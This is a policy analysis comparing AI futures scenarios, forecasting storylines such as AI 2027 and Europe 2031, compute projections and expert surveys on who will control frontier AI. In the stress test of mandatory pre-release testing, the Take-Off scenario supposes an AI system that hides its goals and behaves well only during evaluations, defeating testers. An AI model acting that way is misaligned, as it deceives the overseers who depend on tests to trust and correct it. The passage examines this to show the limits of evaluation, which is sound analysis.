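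The change is surprising, because the office named more leading developers in 2026. Its 2023 examples were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by 2026 it had added xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It also cited Epoch's three-month lag for open-weight models. Two other figures it cited do support concentration. It expected the cost of the largest training runs to exceed $1 billion by 2027, and it put Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors at 92%. Expecting concentration is defensible if those training costs keep followers from ever taking the lead. However, the office didn't specify in either finding how many companies count as "a few", so nobody can score the findings properly. A checkable version might be that at most five organisations will have a model within six months of the best one at the end of 2029.

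### Other choices of axes

A set of scenarios is useful only for questions that its axes cover. The OECD's scenarios of February 2026, which the International AI Safety Report also uses, describe four paths for AI capability, from a stall to an acceleration. They can help a government decide how often to update its safety tests, but they are less useful for deciding which companies to test, because each path could involve one company or twenty.

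The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, arranges its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. CFG's *AI Preparedness* lists the five scenarios: Plateau, where progress slows; Big AI, where the market consolidates; Arms Race, between the United States and China; Diplomacy, where countries cooperate; and Takeoff, where AI automates its own improvement.

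CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. CFG started with 25 candidate questions and dropped those that mainly cause or follow from the others. For example, it left out job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

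Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. CFG lists four exclusions, such as an arms race without automated AI research, and applying only those would leave 210. Its team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten main narratives, partly by judging which futures mattered most for policy, and revised them with 20 experts. Because the scenarios depended on these judgments as well as the formal method, other people could have started from the same nine questions and ended with different scenarios.

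CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* leaves out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. (The settings printed beside this exclusion rule describe the opposite case, probably by mistake.) The paper acknowledges that open-weight models support innovation and prevent power from concentrating, but its scenarios can't show a government what it would lose by restricting harmless open models.

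The definitions also limit what the questions cover. CFG calls an open-weight model powerful only if its developer used more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI judged to be about level with GPT-5, was trained with about a hundredth of that, by Epoch's estimate. An open model could therefore become dangerous while the answer to CFG's question was still no.

Gahntz varies two features of the market: how interchangeable AI models become, and how much capital a company needs to build a competitive one.

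| | Models are interchangeable | Models remain different |
|---|---|---|
| Low capital barriers | Generic AI: training gets much cheaper, more companies reach the frontier, and profits move to applications | Specialized Frontiers: companies lead in particular fields thanks to their own data and ties to an industry |
| High capital barriers | Brent Crude AI: models are a commodity like oil, but only very large companies can produce them | Big AI: each generation needs more computing power, data and capital, so a few companies dominate |

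These axes closely match parts of the entry model. Capital barriers correspond to the fixed cost F, and interchangeability makes price competition fiercer. The Brent Crude AI scenario needs a further assumption, because pure price competition would keep the companies from recovering F. Oil producers avoid this problem because limited capacity keeps the price above the cost of pumping the next barrel. A lasting shortage of chips could have the same effect on AI prices.

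According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify the current valuations of frontier developers, while chip and computing suppliers do well in all four futures. A competition authority could decide to watch those suppliers whatever happens to the developers. Specialized Frontiers also raises a problem for safety laws that rely on compute thresholds, because a biology model trained on a company's private data might be dangerous at a size far below any threshold. Neither axis covers whether AI systems obey their operators, so these futures are of little use for studying loss of control.

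*Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, bases its scenarios on four uncertainties. Two concern the role of government: whether countries coordinate their rules, and whether the market or the state drives research. The others are whether AI progress is exponential or levels off, and whether AI automates human work or assists it.

The differences are clearest with a single decision, such as whether a medium-sized country should pay for its own frontier model:

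| Scenarios | What they can help the country decide |
|---|---|
| OECD | How quickly the model might become obsolete |
| CFG | Whether it would protect the country from dominant companies or from a race between two powers |
| Gahntz | Whether to buy a cheap general model and spend the money on specialised ones |
| CEPS | Whether the state should lead the project, and whether to coordinate with other countries |
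| Government Office for Science | How dependence on foreign AI might affect jobs, security and the economy |

### A stress test of mandatory testing before release

In a policy stress test, officials imagine they have adopted a policy and work out how it would perform in each scenario. The Government Office for Science tells them to identify the features that would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now.

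Suppose a British law requires any developer that trains a model above a compute threshold to give it to AISI for testing before releasing it in the UK. Ministers can block the release if the tests reveal a serious danger.

In the Open Frontier scenario, the law fails to regulate many important models. Businesses prefer open-weight models that need less computing power, and some of these would probably fall below the threshold. Many leading models are Chinese, and Western rules have little influence on their developers. A company without a British office could publish its model's weights on a foreign website, and anyone in Britain could download them the same day.

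A lower threshold would cover more models, but users could still retrain a model after AISI had approved it. Criminals would then run a version that had no safeguards and that AISI had never seen. In 2023, the Government Office for Science concluded that if highly capable open-source AI emerged, effective laws might have to cover anyone who develops or uses it. The rules could then apply to thousands of companies and individuals instead of a few dozen companies, even though most of them pose no danger.

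Testing could still give defenders a warning. If AISI finds that a closed model can break into a common type of server, it can tell the people who run those servers before an open model can break into them. But in Open Frontier, the open models are so close behind that the warning might come only weeks ahead.

In the Take-Off scenario, the law needs to cover very few developers, but AISI's test before the British release comes too late. The US government uses the leading system first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. The system might therefore have been running critical infrastructure abroad for half a year by the time AISI tests it.

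Britain could require a test before a developer uses the system internally, but it has no authority over a partnership led by the US government, so it would need Washington's agreement. Even then, the result might be wrong, because the system in this scenario hides its goals and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. If the system passed, people might be persuaded to give it more control, which could make things worse. Failing the test might change nothing, since the race with China has led the people in charge to dismiss safety concerns.

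Take-Off assumes that the deception succeeds, so the scenario is not evidence that real tests would fail. It does show that the law relies on evaluators being able to recognise a model that behaves well only during tests. The Government Office for Science includes a related possibility in its examples of shocks, that agreed safety checks do not work because nobody can evaluate a general system in every possible use.

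Different amendments would help in each scenario. Extending the law to hosting companies and people who modify models would make the law somewhat harder to avoid in Open Frontier but achieve little in Take-Off. An access agreement with Washington is essential in Take-Off but would do nothing about Chinese open-weight models.

The law does better in Augmented Growth. Allied countries already share safety standards there, and most of the leading developers are American companies that want to sell in those countries. The law's main remaining problem is checking that other countries comply. Officials who tested the law only in that scenario would probably think it worked.

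Officials sometimes leave scenarios out. The Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off in its own study, because it treated advanced AI as a given. This is a reasonable way to explore severe pressure on the health service, but it also removed Open Frontier, the only scenario with many frontier suppliers. Yet one of the department's questions was whether hospitals might become locked in to a single platform.

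CFG tested a larger number of policies and reports that twenty perform well in all five of its scenarios. CFG both wrote the scenarios and chose the policies, so a test of the list by a second team using different scenarios would be a better check.

### What the authors leave out, and their reasons

The Government Office for Science leaves out probabilities because it thinks even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and more data or calculation cannot resolve such deep uncertainty. CFG considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each future and the decisions that might lead to it.

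Officials with a limited budget still have to weigh the scenarios against each other, even though these are good reasons not to invent precise numbers. Suppose a testing programme costs £50 million a year and would prevent £200 million of damage a year in Open Frontier and none in the other four scenarios. If the five scenarios are equally likely, the expected benefit is £40 million a year and the programme is not worth its cost. If Open Frontier has a 40% chance, the expected benefit is £80 million a year and the programme is worth its cost. Officials who avoid choosing probabilities will probably treat the scenarios as equally likely without noticing.

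The scenarios overlap, which makes it hard to assign probabilities to them later. The office says the real future will contain elements of several, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance of specific events within the scenarios, such as an open-weight model being no more than a month behind the best closed model by 2030.

The office also leaves new UK policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them. In 2023 it accepted that this would make every scenario difficult. It deliberately included no largely favourable one because most of its experts believed good outcomes would require government action. In 2026 it added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

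The office applies this rule inconsistently. In Augmented Growth, Britain and the other Five Eyes nations have agreed on shared safety standards. Other governments act freely throughout the set. Some restrict chip exports, and in Take-Off China nationalises AI companies. A British official can test a domestic law against these scenarios, but in Augmented Growth part of Britain's foreign policy has already succeeded.

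Leaving policy out of the scenarios also makes it harder to see how a policy would change the industry. Mandatory testing could drive out small developers that cannot afford it, or attract customers who trust tested products. The Government Office for Science encourages officials to consider whether a proposal would make some scenarios more likely. It also recommends backcasting, or choosing a preferred future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. But the narratives have a fixed number of frontier developers, so officials have to estimate any effect on that number by other means, such as a model of market entry.

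The remaining problem is that the uncertainties are linked. The office's glossary says that axes should be independent, but an annex to the same document describes many connections between them. Faster progress tends to reduce security because safety measures take time to catch up, and more capable AI tends to bring wider use and greater job losses. After reviewers' comments, the office separated job losses from use so that readers would not confuse how many people use AI with its effect on employment. That makes the narratives clearer, but readers can still take six separate scores to mean that any combination is equally possible.

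In 2026 the office linked faster progress to narrower distribution more closely than it had in 2023. The two scenarios with the slowest progress score 3 and 5 for distribution, and the one with the fastest scores 2. By merging Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, the office removed the only scenario in which AI becomes extremely capable and is also widely available. Yet its own evidence shows that open-weight models have been catching up during a period of rapid progress.

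A regulator can rebuild the missing case by adding a shock to Take-Off, such as someone stealing the leading model's weights and publishing them. Mandatory testing would then fail for reasons from both scenarios. AISI would not have examined the model before the theft, its tests might not reveal the model's hidden goals, and no government could recall the copies.

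## Single detailed storylines and their influence on policy

Officials who read several scenarios still have to choose which one to prepare for. Some forecasters instead write a single scenario, detailing dates, companies and decisions. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team published *AI 2027*, in which an American company automates AI research and builds superhuman AI within a year. In June 2026, a group of researchers, think-tankers and investors published *Europe 2031*, which uses the same form to show how Europe could lose access to the best models. In both scenarios, very few companies control the most advanced AI.

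### Why write only one future

Kokotajlo first tried the method in his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right and lists the exceptions. He expected American restrictions on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI that beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. Astral Codex Ten's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

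Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland describe the method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are following it and how fast, and then adjusts the forecast. The detail makes checking possible, but it also makes the whole story less likely to come true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland accepts this trade-off because he thinks specific hypotheses are worth working out even when each is improbable.

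Storylines also reach people who don't read forecasts. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (2026), a podcast debate, *Europe 2031* co-author Maximilian Negele says the group had tried writing papers and making its case to policymakers, but neither had a lasting effect. RAND Europe (2025) had given the European Commission much the same core advice eleven months earlier in an ordinary consultation response, which drew far less attention.

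A likely reason is that officials given a range, such as Kumar and Manning's 103 to 306 models, have to work out what either end would mean for them. One of the two main characters in *Europe 2031* is a young policy officer at the Commission, so a reader in Brussels can see which decisions a colleague would have to make, and when.

### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

The story's technical supplements include *Compute Forecast*, in which Dean (2025) estimates how many AI chips the world will have, who will use them and for what. He counts them in H100 equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024.

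Dean expects chip efficiency to grow 1.35 times a year and chip production 1.65 times. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit production. He thinks capacity for each will double every year, but divides that growth by 1.2 because the manufacturing is getting harder. Together, the gains in efficiency and production increase total computing power about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

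He then assumes that the leading company's share of this total rises from 5% to between 15% and 20%, growing by a factor of about 1.5 each year. The leader's computing power therefore grows by a factor of 3.4 each year (2.25 × 1.5).

Kumar and Manning used this 3.4 as the growth rate for all AI computing, but in Dean's forecast it applies only to the leader. Replacing it with 2.25 lowers their combined rate from 4.1 to about 3.3, which matches the growth Stanford HAI measured, and lowers their model count only modestly.

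The last step divides up the leader's computing power:

| Use | 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls his estimates of chip production and distribution uncertain but informed. He describes this table as a best guess, and it depends on the rapid progress in the story. The 2024 column may be wrong. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing that year, so experiments probably took much more of the total than the table's 4%.

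### One American leader and one Chinese rival

*AI 2027* calls its leading company OpenBrain and China's main developer DeepCent. It places the other American developers three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Dean assumes for illustration that OpenAI is the leader, with 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027, followed by Google's most advanced AI work with 16%, and xAI and a unified Chinese effort with 12% each.

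These shares don't imply a lead of three to nine months. If g = 3 in the catch-up formula, which is near the low end of the estimates, and everyone's computing power grows 3.4 times a year, Google, with four-fifths of the leader's computing power, would be about one month behind, and China less than three. By Dean's estimates, Google was already using slightly more computing power for this work than OpenAI at the end of 2024.

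The large lead comes instead from the assumption that AI speeds up AI research. In Dean's table, the leader's AI systems make research four times as fast in early 2027, ten times by the second quarter and 50 times by the third. At ten times the normal speed, a company that starts three months before its rivals does two and a half years' worth of research in that time. Korinek and Vipra had described this feedback loop without estimating its strength. *AI 2027* gives estimates, but they are much less certain than Dean's forecast of chip production. Someone can accept that forecast and still expect several companies to stay level.

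The forecast of a single Chinese rival depends on Dean's political assumption that China will pool its computing power in one national project. Dean also expects China's share of the world's computing power to stay roughly constant. If four Chinese developers split the 12% equally, the formula would put each about ten months behind the leader instead of three.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the story. This figure averages over categories of prediction, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and the AI Futures Project didn't want those to dominate. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

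In AI 2027, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence takes up the year 2027, starting 21 months after the story's publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the leap would start around December 2027 and end in mid-2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

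The individual results are uneven:

- On SWE-Bench Verified, the programming test, the story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- METR, a research organisation, measures the longest coding tasks that AI can complete reliably. These have lengthened at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central projection, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error.
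- No company seemed to have done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The forecast had runs of 10²⁷ FLOP finishing by May 2025 and four times that by February 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland stress that they are very unsure about this one, since developers disclose so little.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team wrote that revenue had moved further ahead.

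In the story, the leading company reaches annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualised, and the company listed at a valuation of about $2 trillion, so the story's financial predictions have been more accurate than its predictions about training runs.

The story's prediction about the gap between leading companies was inaccurate. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, about what their shares of computing power alone would suggest. One reader objected that it no longer made sense to name a leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas. China doesn't have one clear leader either. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have each led at different times, and CAISI has measured China's best models at six to eight months behind the leading American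 ones. A treaty negotiator who relied on the story would have prepared to deal with two companies when there were at least six. The story could still be right about concentration, because it predicts that most of it will happen in 2027, once AI is doing the research.

### Who used *AI 2027*

The best-known official to mention the story is the US vice-president, JD Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. His remark shows that the story reached the top of the US government, but not that it changed any policy.

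The influence of Dean's work on other forecasters is easier to trace. Kumar and Manning used its growth rate to estimate how many models European law would cover, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from the same team's projections. An error in Dean's work could therefore reach officials through documents that look independent of it.

### A story about European dependence

The European story forecasts that AI's impact will match or exceed that of the industrial revolution within years. It argues that Europe can't catch up in large language models and has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, so it will depend on American models, and Washington can cut off its access.

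In the story, criminals use a powerful open-weight model for a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027. The United States and China respond by banning such models, which removes Europe's main alternative. By 2029 computing power is so scarce that Washington rations frontier AI by country. Most of Europe is placed in the second tier and has its allocation from American cloud companies halved. In 2031 the White House moves to take control of ASML, Europe's last source of leverage.

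The authors make five recommendations:

- build far more computing capacity, partly with American companies, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models
- form a small coalition with countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea
- make it easier for firms to reorganise around AI, while retraining and supporting displaced workers
- concentrate on robotics and industrial AI
- offer the public a positive vision of AI

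The first is the most expensive. *Europe 2031* projects about 370 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide in 2031. Announced projects would give Europe 21 of these, and the paper calls for 15% of the total, or about 55. A percentage target, like a threshold tied to the frontier, adjusts if the forecast is wrong. But planners of power stations and grid connections need a figure in gigawatts years ahead. *Europe 2031* has already lowered the *AI 2027* team's earlier projection, which was 435 gigawatts by 2030.

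### Did it change the debate?

The strongest evidence of the story's influence comes from a critic, Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. She attended many closed-door meetings after the story came out. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Kaltheuner (2026) reports that within weeks elites went from discussing how Europe could achieve sovereignty to discussing how it could get frontier models at any cost. She doesn't name the meetings or the participants, but says several participants told her privately that they wanted to understand the issue better. The story also spread beyond specialists. In July the Austrian magazine News ran a long article about it in German, *Europe2031* (2026), by Chivers, the journalist who had turned the scenario into a novella.

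Other events could explain the shift. The Future Society's *European AI compute* reports that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-American access to its two most capable models. The story, published only a few days earlier, had placed such restrictions in 2029. Negele admits that the timing was lucky and helped it go viral. Officials had also been discussing the problem before then. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes an April meeting where experts advised on how Europe could secure access to frontier models.

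The story probably sped up a debate that had already begun. Kaltheuner documents a change in what people said in meetings, which is weaker evidence than a changed budget or law. The new consensus may also have been shallow. At the end of November, an EU envoy was still saying that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

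### Kaltheuner's critique and Negele's answers

Kaltheuner agrees that the issue is urgent, but objects that the scenario describes in detail what happens if Europe ignores a real danger and omits what happens if it spends heavily on a danger that isn't real. She identifies five premises behind the plan, then criticizes the guarantees of access, which amount to a sixth.

| What the plan needs | Kaltheuner's objection |
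|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy within years | Even transformative technologies may spread slowly and unevenly |
| The frontier's lead is large and lasts | Other models have matched frontier capabilities within months |
| Frontier developers capture great value | They have lost tens of billions, and interchangeable models would sell on price |
| Countries gain more from using frontier models than they pay | The developers set the prices, and cheaper models may be good enough |
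| Europe can do well in robotics and industrial AI | American cloud companies are already competing there |
| American guarantees of access hold | In the story itself, Washington cuts access as soon as computing power is scarce |

The last objection is the most damaging because it uses the scenario's own plot as evidence against the scenario's main recommendation. Von Thun similarly argues in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* that inviting American data centres would make the bleak future more likely.

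Some of her other points are less fair. She correctly calculates that 55 gigawatts running continuously would use more electricity than Germany did in 2024, but she compares that target with the 2 gigawatts Europe has today. The paper forecasts that Europe will reach 21 gigawatts even without the plan, so the plan would add about 34. She also says the proposed labour reform weakens protections, but doesn't mention that it includes retraining and income support.

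Negele, speaking only for himself, had answered several of these arguments in a debate with her published four days before her essay. He agreed that the story depends on assumptions that could prove wrong and that governments should plan for other futures too. But he said that even if models become interchangeable, computing power will still determine how intensively a country can use them. He added that data centres on European soil would give Europe bargaining power, since it could physically shut them down.

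Kaltheuner replied that if models become cheap, the profits will go to the owners of the computing power, who under this plan would largely be American companies. On leverage, she pointed out that Europe's energy trade with Russia had not prevented a war. The leverage Negele describes does seem weak in a crisis, because shutting down the data centres would also cut off the European companies that rely on them.

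Negele also denied that the group wanted public funds spent on computing capacity. He said it wanted to attract private money that would otherwise go to data centres elsewhere. But the written recommendation calls for "public and private capital" on a scale unknown in peacetime, so Kaltheuner had good reason to ask who would pay.

They disagree less about cheaper measures. Negele wants more capital for growing companies and easier hiring of senior engineers, and Kaltheuner wants customers to be able to switch between suppliers. None of these measures depends on a particular forecast. CFG, which looked for measures that work across several futures, also listed a unified European capital market among its urgent actions.

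### The conjunction problem

If each of the six conditions in the table independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For that chance to reach 50%, each condition would need a probability of about 89%. These numbers are illustrative, but a plan can look sound at every step and still depend on a combination of conditions that probably won't all hold.

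Adding detail to a storyline makes it less probable, but people tend to find it more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could not happen unless the first group's did. The vivid detail that gets officials to read a storyline can therefore also lead them to overestimate its probability.

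The calculation gives too low a probability if the conditions tend to hold together. Rapid AI progress, for example, would make both a lasting frontier lead and large profits more likely. Suppose there is a 70% chance of rapid progress, and each condition has a 95% chance of holding if progress is rapid and a 45% chance if it is not. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the probability that all six hold is now 0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶, or 52%, which is twice the earlier figure.

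Correlation can also lower the plan's chance of success. The more valuable frontier AI becomes, the more tempting it is for Washington to keep it, so the guarantees are least reliable in the future where Europe most needs them. In the same example, the first five conditions all hold 55% of the time. If the guarantees survive in only half of those cases, the chance that the whole chain holds falls back to 27%.

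Whether Europe should build the data centres depends on the size of the loss they would prevent as well as on the probability that they will be needed. If they are useful only when all six conditions hold, that loss has to be about four times their cost to justify building them at a probability of 26%, and about twice their cost at 52%. If Negele is right that computing power is useful even when models are interchangeable, the plan doesn't need all six conditions, and a smaller loss would justify it.

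Another defence doesn't depend on probabilities. The text says that the story is "not meant to be a prediction" and that the exact dates don't matter. Working through one future in detail can reveal weaknesses that a table of market shares would miss. In the 2028 chapter, the US presses the Netherlands to restrict ASML's exports, other European countries offer little support, and the Dutch give in without getting anything in return. A year later, the EU can't retaliate against rationing because it lacks the votes. Governments would lose little by agreeing now on how to respond to such pressure, even if they think the rest of the story is far-fetched.

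This defence works well for cheap precautions but not for the 55 gigawatts, because a government can't decide whether to spend that much without some idea of how likely the story is. The story comes with no probability, although Negele himself said the American order of June 2026 "somewhat vindicated our prediction".

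## Surveys of experts about who will control advanced AI

Officials can learn from a storyline what one small team expects, but not how many other experts would agree. In the spring of 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, asked more than 350 people in its network how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. They split almost evenly between a few and dozens. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked a panel of 339 experts narrower questions since 2025, and the answers to some of those questions are already known.

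### What the foreign policy experts expect

Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, answered the main question by moving a slider. The scale runs from "2-3 actors capable of building frontier systems" to dozens of actors that can each develop such systems independently. A second slider runs from common rules that bind all major countries to a separate framework in each.

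In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% of respondents chose the concentrated half of the first scale and 54% the diffused half. Only 10% put the slider between 40 and 60. Respondents agreed much more about governance, which over 80% expected to be fragmented. On a scale where 100 means full coherence, the median answer was 29 and the mean was 32.

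CFR combines the two questions into four futures:

| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated capability | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| Diffused capability | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

The published totals imply that at least 34% of respondents expect Fragmented Multipolarity and at least 26% expect Contested Hegemony. Less than 20% expect either Inclusive Governance or Regulated Bipolarity, which is roughly what a treaty between Washington and Beijing would aim for.

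CFR also asked how seven events would change these expectations if they happened within three years:

| Event | Who can build frontier AI | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| A state takes control of a leading lab | Over 60%: more concentrated | – |
| Serious AI accident | Over 60%: more concentrated | Over 70%: more coherent |
| US–China conflict | 53%: more concentrated | 53%: more fragmented |
| Binding international treaty | 43%: more concentrated | Over 70%: more coherent |
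| Open model that matches the frontier | Over 65%: more diffused | – |
| Shared computing among Global South states | Over 65%: more diffused | – |
| Large protests against AI | 54%: little effect | 44%: more coherent |

The treaty affects governance almost by definition. Its effect on capability is more interesting, and Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which limited the number of nuclear powers.

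CFR asked respondents what a serious accident would do if one happened, so we don't know how likely they think an accident is. In its July summary, however, CFR claims that over 70% of them see a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. CFR also asked respondents to assume that binding global rules would emerge, so the finding that a US–China agreement is the most likely source of those rules doesn't tell us how likely respondents think the rules are.

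Three-quarters of respondents think non-state actors will gain leverage over states, and nearly 70% think frontier labs and large technology firms will gain the most. Only 5% believe regulators, courts and other domestic institutions will keep pace with AI.

### Who answered

CFR emailed the survey to its own members and those of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. Among respondents who gave personal details, 84% worked from North America and 3% from East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is nearly useless for learning what Chinese experts expect. Only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research. 39% rated their knowledge of AI technology at four or five out of five, compared with 73% for international relations.

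Other panels have a different geographic mix. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts on AI risk, of whom 43% came from North America, 36% from Europe and 8% from Asia. But any panel of volunteers can be unrepresentative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, notes that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

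In CFR's survey, older respondents were less likely to expect concentration. Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected it, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those 65 or older, who were the largest group. If half of the respondents had been 35 to 49, 30% had been 50 to 64 and 20% had been older, and the same share of each group had expected concentration, the overall figure would have been 53%, and CFR would have reported the opposite majority.

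The actual majority is also slim. Even in a random sample of 362 people, chance could move the result by about five percentage points either way.

### Why they split

CFR thinks the two camps disagree because one expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. This explanation is plausible, but CFR did not ask respondents to explain their answers to this question.

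The two views are also more compatible than CFR suggests. As Pilz and colleagues argued, cheaper training can spread old capabilities while the leading developers stay ahead. Respondents who imagined dozens of countries with today's best AI may have chosen diffusion even though CFR told them that the frontier would advance. Brandt and Segal acknowledge that respondents may have understood diffusion differently.

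The slider makes this worse because only its ends are defined. Suppose "dozens" means 36, and two respondents both expect 15 frontier developers. One spaces the numbers evenly from 2.5 to 36 and puts the slider at 37. The other thinks in ratios, so that going from 5 developers to 10 is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, and puts it at 67. CFR would count the first respondent in the concentrated camp and the second in the diffused camp, even though they expect the same number of developers.

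CFR also left "actor" undefined. If the United States and China had five frontier companies each, some respondents might count two actors (the countries) and others ten (the companies). A later question in the survey is clearer, with options that include a US–China duopoly far ahead of everyone else, a duopoly with several near-peers, and five or more actors at or near the frontier. Brandt and Segal don't report results for that question in their text.

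A Delphi survey could have shown how much of the disagreement was real. In such a survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. One such survey took 272 experts on AI risk through three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Centralisation of power was among the top three concerns of 23.5% of them, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. This figure measures how much they worry about concentration of power rather than how likely they think it is.

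### Turning many answers into one number

Brandt and Segal were right to report the split instead of one typical answer. Suppose 11 experts forecast the number of frontier developers in 2035, and six say 3 while five say 30. The median, or middle answer, is 3. If one expert switches from 3 to 30, the median rises to 30. The mean rises only from 15.3 to 17.7, but nobody on the panel expects a number near either. A regulator that hired enough staff to oversee the mean number of developers would have the wrong number of staff whichever group was right.

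The Forecasting Research Institute faces the same problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel consists of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, whereas CFR told respondents to expect its survey to take 10 to 12 minutes.

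*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) usually reports medians. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%.

To show this spread, LEAP asks for a range as well as a central forecast on many questions. Murphy and colleagues then combine the experts' ranges into one pooled distribution. Its variance, a standard measure of spread, has two parts:

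total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

In the example with 11 experts, suppose the six who say 3 have a standard deviation of 1 and the five who say 30 have a standard deviation of 8. The average variance within forecasts is (6 × 1 + 5 × 64) / 11, or about 30, and the variance between them is about 181. Disagreement therefore accounts for 86% of the total variance. Across LEAP's questions it accounts for 51%, so the experts' own uncertainty contributes about as much as their disagreement.

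Medians are unsuitable when experts divide 100% among several outcomes, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If three experts each give 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%. Murphy and colleagues use averages for such questions.

The wording of these questions matters. For example, LEAP asked experts to predict how panellists would describe AI progress in 2030, and on average they expected 23% to call it "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers objected.

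The background figures that a survey gives experts can also shift their answers. LEAP told experts that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours in 2024, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the source implied that the 2% figure should have been about 4.1%. If the experts reached their forecast by multiplying the starting figure by nine, they would have forecast about 37% from the later one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this effect, called anchoring, among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

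### What the panel expects of the industry

The industry forecasts below come from Murphy and colleagues and from two later Forecasting Research Institute reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Question | Starting point | Median expert | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly private investment in AI worldwide, 2030 | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion | – |
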